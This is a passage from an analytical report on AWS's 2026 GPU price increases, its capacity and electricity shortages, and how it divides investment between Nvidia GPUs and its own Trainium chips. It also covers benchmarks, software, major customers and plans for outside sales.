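AWS gave supply and demand as its reason both times. Its spokesperson told ITPro that the January prices reflected "the supply/demand patterns we expect this quarter". Corey Quinn, a cloud economist quoted by InfoQ, disagreed, calling the change "a policy decision" because AWS had changed its published rates by the same percentage in every region. It seems unlikely that supply tightened equally everywhere, but a company can respond to a general shortage with a uniform increase. By July, AWS was charging more for P5 and P5en in the US than elsewhere.

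Prices outside AWS also suggest that GPUs are scarce. Nebius, a smaller cloud company, raised its pay-as-you-go prices for some Nvidia chips effective 1 October, its second increase in three months, according to KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*. An index of B200 rental prices outside the largest clouds was $6.01 per GPU-hour in October, 40 percent above its January low, as 龙 reports.

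AWS charges about twice the same index's price for a B200, which suggests that it has some market power. Some of the difference pays for guaranteed dates and a place in an UltraCluster, which a customer renting a few GPUs at short notice may not need. AWS can probably also charge more because many customers already keep their data and software there, and moving them takes time.

Rising costs explain less of AWS's price increases. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to each GPU, has limited how many GPUs manufacturers can make, according to The Next Web's *AWS raises GPU prices 20% as the memory crunch bites*. An engineer quoted by InfoQ suggested in January that Nvidia had raised its prices and AWS was passing the increase on. Nvidia reportedly told large customers in August that its systems would cost over 15 percent more, but only from early 2027 (Novaknown, *Nvidia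 Told Major Customers AI Systems Will Cost 15% More*, 2026). AWS also raised the price of P4de, which it introduced in 2022, and the cost of new chips doesn't change what Amazon paid for those older ones, though it makes customers more willing to rent them.

Part of the rise came from the end of an unusually large discount. In March 2025 a P5 Capacity Block cost 68 percent less than the same machine On-Demand. The June cut in On-Demand prices reduced the gap to 43 percent, in line with the 40 to 50 percent discount that AWS describes in a post reproduced in traeai's *使用 EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML 和 SageMaker Training Plans*. By July 2026 the gap was 25 percent in the US. At least for P5, the Reddit user quoted by InfoQ was wrong to accuse AWS of advertising the On-Demand price while charging more through Capacity Blocks.

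The discount gave AWS room to raise prices, but it doesn't explain why AWS raised them in 2026 after three cuts. Scarcity explains the timing better, especially since other companies' prices also rose that year.

### How tight supply is now

On a podcast released on 23 October 2026, Jassy said that AWS's large allocations were sold out for 2026 and "largely sold out" for 2027, and that "a good chunk" of 2028 was gone, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Large AWS Capacity Blocks Are Sold Out for 2026* (2026). He was talking about large advance commitments, not the short reservations that AWS sells as Capacity Blocks, despite the article's headline. At the end of June, Amazon still had about $496 billion of work to deliver under long-term contracts, mostly for AWS.

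AWS reserves some capacity for On-Demand customers, though Jassy acknowledged that it can't meet every request. Engineers discussing his remarks said they had trouble getting even ordinary EC2 instances On-Demand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026). These anecdotes suggest that the shortage now extends beyond GPUs.

The main bottleneck at AWS has also changed. In 2023 the industry couldn't package enough chips. In 2026, according to the internal documents that 龙 describes, AWS was storing Nvidia GB300 racks in warehouses because its data centers had room for them but not enough electricity. Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion worth of these racks in August and about $3 billion each month after that. Its spokesperson said it is best practice to keep hardware near a site until the power is ready.

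The memory shortage makes new equipment more expensive. Higher prices for memory and other components added $20 billion to Amazon's planned spending for 2026, according to CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings*. Racks waiting for electricity already have their memory chips, so the shortage can't be keeping them out of service.

Adding more electricity will take time. Jassy said that Amazon has to start investing in a data center about two years before it can install servers there, while it can order the servers only a few months ahead. Amazon has 44 gigawatts of data center capacity in development in the US, more than three times the 13.9 gigawatts it operates, but it still expects demand to exceed supply in 2027, even though it had promised Jassy that the shortage would be over by then.

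GPUs are also hard to get from smaller providers. In *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era* (Stevens, 2026), Aran Khanna, chief executive of Archera, said that customers had to sign a two-year commitment and pay 25 to 30 percent upfront "just to get access to a B300". Archera sells insurance for such commitments, so he has an interest in making them sound risky.

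## How does AWS divide its effort between Nvidia and Trainium?

AWS also rents out Trainium, an AI chip designed by Amazon's chip group, Annapurna Labs. AWS has recently added somewhat more Trainium chips than Nvidia GPUs, but the GPUs probably account for most of the new computing power because each one can do more.

### Why AWS designs its own chip

AWS develops Trainium mainly to reduce costs. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 75 percent for its 2025 financial year, so making its products cost about a quarter of what customers paid. With its own chip, AWS can keep much of that margin or pass it on to customers. In his 2026 letter to shareholders, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, predicted that Trainium would eventually save tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending. He also expected AWS's operating margin to be several percentage points higher than if it ran inference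 on other companies' chips. He made these forecasts while defending about $200 billion of planned spending.

Jassy cites Graviton, the general-purpose processor that Amazon introduced in 2018, as a precedent for Trainium. He wrote that Graviton offers up to 40 percent more performance per dollar than rival processors, and that 98 percent of EC2's 1,000 largest customers use it. But Trainium is harder to adopt, because AI developers have spent years tuning their code for Nvidia's chips, while most ordinary programs need few changes to run on Graviton.

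Trainium's attraction for customers is price. According to Jassy, Trainium2 delivered about 30 percent more performance per dollar than comparable GPUs, and Trainium3 delivers 30 to 40 percent more than Trainium2. He didn't name the GPUs or the prices he used, and the comparison depends heavily on the prices. For example, a 30 percent advantage over P5en at its original On-Demand price would have disappeared when AWS cut that price by 25 percent in June 2025.

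Trainium also gives AWS some control over supply. AWS can decide how many Trainium chips to order, whereas Nvidia divides its GPUs among AWS and its competitors. TrendForce reported in 2025 that Jassy said AWS had never relied on a single vendor for any major technology. But the shortages that limit Nvidia also affect Trainium. Trainium3 uses the same kind of scarce high-bandwidth memory, and it needs electricity, as do the GPUs waiting in Amazon's warehouses.

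### Why AWS keeps buying from Nvidia

Many customers want Nvidia GPUs, and Jassy wrote in the same letter that AWS "will always have customers who choose to run NVIDIA". If AWS couldn't supply them, those customers might take their other business elsewhere too. In the keynote reported by Haranas, Garman said customers prefer to run GPUs alongside the data and software they already keep on AWS. He also credited the EFA network, but that reason is less convincing because EFA was weak with small messages in Perplexity's tests.

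Nvidia's software is the second reason. Developers have built AI programs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, since long before Trainium existed. A company with CUDA code can move it between AWS, another cloud and its own data center with few changes. Only AWS offers Trainium, so adapting code to it makes the company more dependent on AWS.

GPUs are also more flexible for AWS itself. When one customer's Capacity Block ends, the next customer can usually run their existing code on the same machine, whatever kind of model they use. That helps old GPUs keep their value, as P4de's price rise in July 2026 suggests.

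AWS is also using some of Nvidia's technology alongside its own chips. In August 2026 the two companies extended their work on NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies' chips connect over Nvidia's fast links, according to TechRadar's *AWS is preparing to unleash 2 million more Nvidia GPUs*.

### From the first Trainium to Trainium4

AWS announced the first Trainium chip in December 2020, a month after P4d went on sale, and started renting it out in 2022. Trainium2 followed in December 2024, with 1.3 petaflops of computing power at 8-bit precision.

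Trainium3 started shipping at the beginning of 2026. Each chip delivers 2.52 petaflops at 8-bit precision and has 144 GB of memory, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026). AWS joins up to 144 of these chips in an UltraServer, for a total of about 363 petaflops. P6e-GB200 reaches almost the same total with 72 GPUs.

Garman said in his keynote that Trainium4 will have ten times Trainium3's computing power at 4 bits, five times its memory bandwidth and twice its memory. That would be 288 GB of memory, close to the roughly 300 GB of a Rubin GPU. He said the chip was performing better than AWS had projected a year earlier and should be twice as power-efficient as Trainium3. AWS expects the first Trainium4 UltraServers in production in the second half of 2027, at least seven months after it started renting out Rubin. Customers had reserved a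 significant part of the Trainium4 supply by the time of Jassy's letter.

### How well Trainium3 runs models

SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, published a comparison of Trainium3 with Nvidia's chips on 27 November 2026. Its AgentX test replays real sessions of AI coding agents on each system. Processing more requests at once usually increases a chip's output but slows the response to each user, so SemiAnalysis tried many configurations and compared output per dollar at each response speed.

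*AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) reports that Trainium3 beat every accelerator except Nvidia's Vera Rubin at every speed. According to EconoTimes, Trainium3 delivered up to 2.28 times as much per dollar as GB300, the system in P6e-GB300. The test used 4-bit versions of GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model.

Most of the 2.28-fold advantage comes from the estimated cost of the chips. SemiAnalysis put the cost of ownership, roughly the cost of buying and running the hardware, at $1.05 an hour for each Trainium3 chip and $2.31 for each GB300 GPU, or 2.2 times as much. EconoTimes also gives Trainium3 a 4 percent lead without explaining what it measures. This is probably the difference in output per chip, since 2.2 × 1.04 is about 2.29, close to the 2.28-fold total.

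A near tie per chip is still a good result for Trainium3, because a GB300 GPU has about twice Trainium3's computing power at 8 bits and considerably more at 4. This supports Chen and colleagues' view that Trainium3's advantage comes from its design as well as from Amazon's low costs. For example, they say that Trainium3 can use its full memory bandwidth even when it moves data in small pieces, which Nvidia's GPUs can't.

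At peak performance, Trainium3 returned the first token within 4.5 seconds for 90 percent of requests, compared with 1.8 seconds on GB300. Coding agents call a model many times in a row, so the delay recurs with each call. Even so, Chen and colleagues found Trainium3 very competitive in the total time to complete a request, which suggests that it recovers much of the lost time once it starts generating the answer.

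Amazon has since announced Trainium3SR, a version that keeps data in very fast memory on the chip. According to *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026), Amazon designed it for decoding, the stage in which a model writes its answer one token at a time. Trainium3SR may do little to shorten the wait for the first token, which comes mainly from the earlier stage, when the model reads the prompt.

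AWS employees, including Trainium's chief architect, explained the chip to SemiAnalysis and helped validate the firm's experiments. Their help probably made the tests of Trainium more accurate, but it also involved AWS in a comparison of its own chip with a competitor's.

The result covers inference and the owner's costs, so it doesn't show whether training on Trainium is cheaper for customers than training on Nvidia. AWS sets rental prices separately, and they can be far above the cost of ownership. In July 2026 it charged $14.04 an hour for each GPU in a P6-B300 Capacity Block, six times SemiAnalysis's estimate of the cost of owning a GPU of the same generation in GB300. Customers save money with Trainium only to the extent that AWS passes on its lower costs. AWS did leave Trainium out of the July price rise.

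Inference is nonetheless the larger market for AWS. Jassy said in October that it brought in "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue, according to *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026).

### Why training has been harder

Software has held Trainium back more in training than in inference. A company that runs a finished model can tune its code for Trainium once and use that code for months. Researchers who train models keep changing their design, and each change may need an operation that the chip's software doesn't support yet.

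Most of these researchers write their code in PyTorch, an open-source framework. Trainium used to run PyTorch code through an add-on called PyTorch/XLA. PyTorch normally runs each operation immediately, which makes errors easier to find. The add-on instead collected operations into a larger program before running them, so researchers had to mark in their code where each training step ended. It also lacked PyTorch's standard tools for dividing a model among many chips, so researchers who used those tools had to rewrite that part of their code.

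AWS has replaced the add-on with TorchNeuron, which runs PyTorch directly on Trainium. *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) describes how SemiAnalysis's engineers tried it on Trainium3 for a couple of weeks. In principle, researchers now only have to change the device name in their code from "cuda" to "neuron". The engineers liked the new software, and they preferred AWS's tool for finding where a program loses time to Nvidia's and AMD's equivalents. They also ran into a couple of bugs, and Chen and Patel judged the software "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem".

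A couple of weeks is enough to show that the new approach works, but not how Trainium3 would hold up in a months-long training run on thousands of chips. For a company that already has working CUDA code, Nvidia is still the safer choice for training. Large AI labs have more reason to consider Trainium, since they can afford engineers to adapt their code and even a small saving on each chip adds up.

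### Who uses which chip

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is Trainium's best-known customer. In late 2025 AWS opened Project Rainier, a system with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, and Anthropic was already running Claude on it. The number was due to pass a million by the end of that year, according to TrendForce. Amazon (2026) announced with its first-quarter results that Anthropic had since secured up to 5 gigawatts of current and future Trainium chips.

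Chen and Patel report that Anthropic uses Trainium2 and Trainium3 to serve its customers and for part of its reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks and learns from how well it did. Generating the attempts is inference, which suits Trainium. Anthropic also uses Nvidia-based P5 instances.

Jassy told investors in late 2025 that Project Rainier was making Trainium more credible, according to The Next Platform's *AWS “Bullish” On Homegrown Trainium AI Accelerators*. The project shows that Trainium works at a very large scale, but it is weaker evidence that a company with no ties to Amazon would choose the chip, because Amazon owns a large stake in Anthropic. Amazon recorded a $16.8 billion gain on that investment in the first quarter of 2026.

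OpenAI has agreements with AWS for both Nvidia GPUs and Trainium. In November 2025 it signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract for hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GPUs in GB200 and GB300 UltraServers. It later committed to about 2 gigawatts of Trainium, starting in 2027. Jassy said OpenAI's more recent commitment to AWS was over $100 billion.

Together, Anthropic and OpenAI could use up to 7 gigawatts of Trainium, equal to about half the data center capacity Amazon now operates in the US (13.9 gigawatts). AWS will first have to build much of the capacity for these agreements.

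Smaller Trainium customers include the startups NEURA Robotics and Odyssey, while Uber and Pinterest have made commitments, according to Amazon's (2026) second-quarter results. Uber is using Trainium3 to train the models behind its ride service.

Many other companies use Trainium without choosing it, through Bedrock, AWS's service for running models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Bedrock does most of its inference on Trainium, according to Jassy's letter. Its customers pay for access to a model and don't have to adapt any code to the chip, so AWS can move their work to Trainium without persuading each of them to switch.

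### How the numbers divide

Amazon said in April 2026 that it had received more than 2.1 million AI chips over the previous 12 months, and that more than half were Trainium. That means at least a million Trainium chips and probably somewhat fewer Nvidia chips. Some of the chips may not have been running yet.

In October, Jassy said AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, Millward reports. That is about 2.25 million chips a year, apparently of all makes. Amazon didn't say how many were Trainium.

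AWS's plans for Nvidia are clearer. It committed to more than a million GPUs starting in 2026, and in August it announced 2 million more for 2027 and 2028. The 2 million would average a million a year, or 44 percent of the October installation rate. Amazon plans to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 than the $220 billion it expects to spend in 2026, so Nvidia's share of the chips could fall below 44 percent. But the August announcement shows AWS is also willing to increase its Nvidia orders.

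Chip counts are a poor measure of computing power. Project Rainier's first 500,000 Trainium2 chips had about the same peak 8-bit computing power as 130,000 Blackwell GPUs, and one Rubin GPU has about as much as seven Trainium3 chips. Nvidia's products also vary, and AWS hasn't said how many of the 2 million GPUs will be the largest training chips.

Suppose AWS installed 1.2 million Trainium3 chips and 1 million GB300 GPUs in a year, which is close to its recent pace and split. Trainium's share would depend on the measure:

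| Measure | Trainium3's share |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | 55% |
| Peak computing power at 8 bits | 38% |
| SemiAnalysis's estimated cost of ownership | 35% |
| Output in AgentX, if the 4 percent lead is per chip | 56% |

Trainium's actual share of computing power in the year to April 2026 was probably below 38 percent, because most of the Trainium chips AWS received that year must have been the weaker Trainium2.

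Revenue figures don't show the split either, because Amazon doesn't report Trainium separately. Its chip business passed an annual revenue rate of $25 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but that includes Graviton and Nitro. Jassy estimated in his letter that the rate, then just over $20 billion, would be about $50 billion if Amazon sold that year's chips to AWS and other companies, as an ordinary chipmaker would. Amazon expected $3 billion worth of GB300 racks each month, or $36 billion a year, so its spending on Nvidia is similar in scale to the estimated market value of all the chips it designs.

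### Selling Trainium outside AWS

Until now, companies have had to rent Trainium from AWS. In his letter, Jassy called it "quite possible" that Amazon would sell racks of its chips to other companies. By July he saw a "real chance" of selling Trainium for data centers Amazon doesn't run, according to Chen's *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (2026). In October he said that Amazon intended to do so in late 2027, as 龙 reports. Amazon gave no prices and named no customers, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans to Make Trainium Available Beyond AWS in Late 2027* (2026).

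Amazon had already separated its chip group, Annapurna, from AWS in December 2025, when it moved the group into an organization led by Peter DeSantis, who reports to Jassy rather than Garman. Xie and colleagues say that the group now has its own profit-and-loss account. They think Amazon can undercut competing chipmakers and still make money because those companies charge "huge markups".

Outside sales would remove one of Trainium's drawbacks, since customers could run the same code in their own data centers. More users would also give developers more reason to write software for the chip. But Jassy described Trainium3 as nearly fully subscribed in 2026, and if supply is still that tight in late 2027, every chip Amazon sells will be one that AWS can't rent out. Customers who can't get enough electricity at AWS but have their own might be the easiest to serve, because Amazon wouldn't have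 to find power for the chips.
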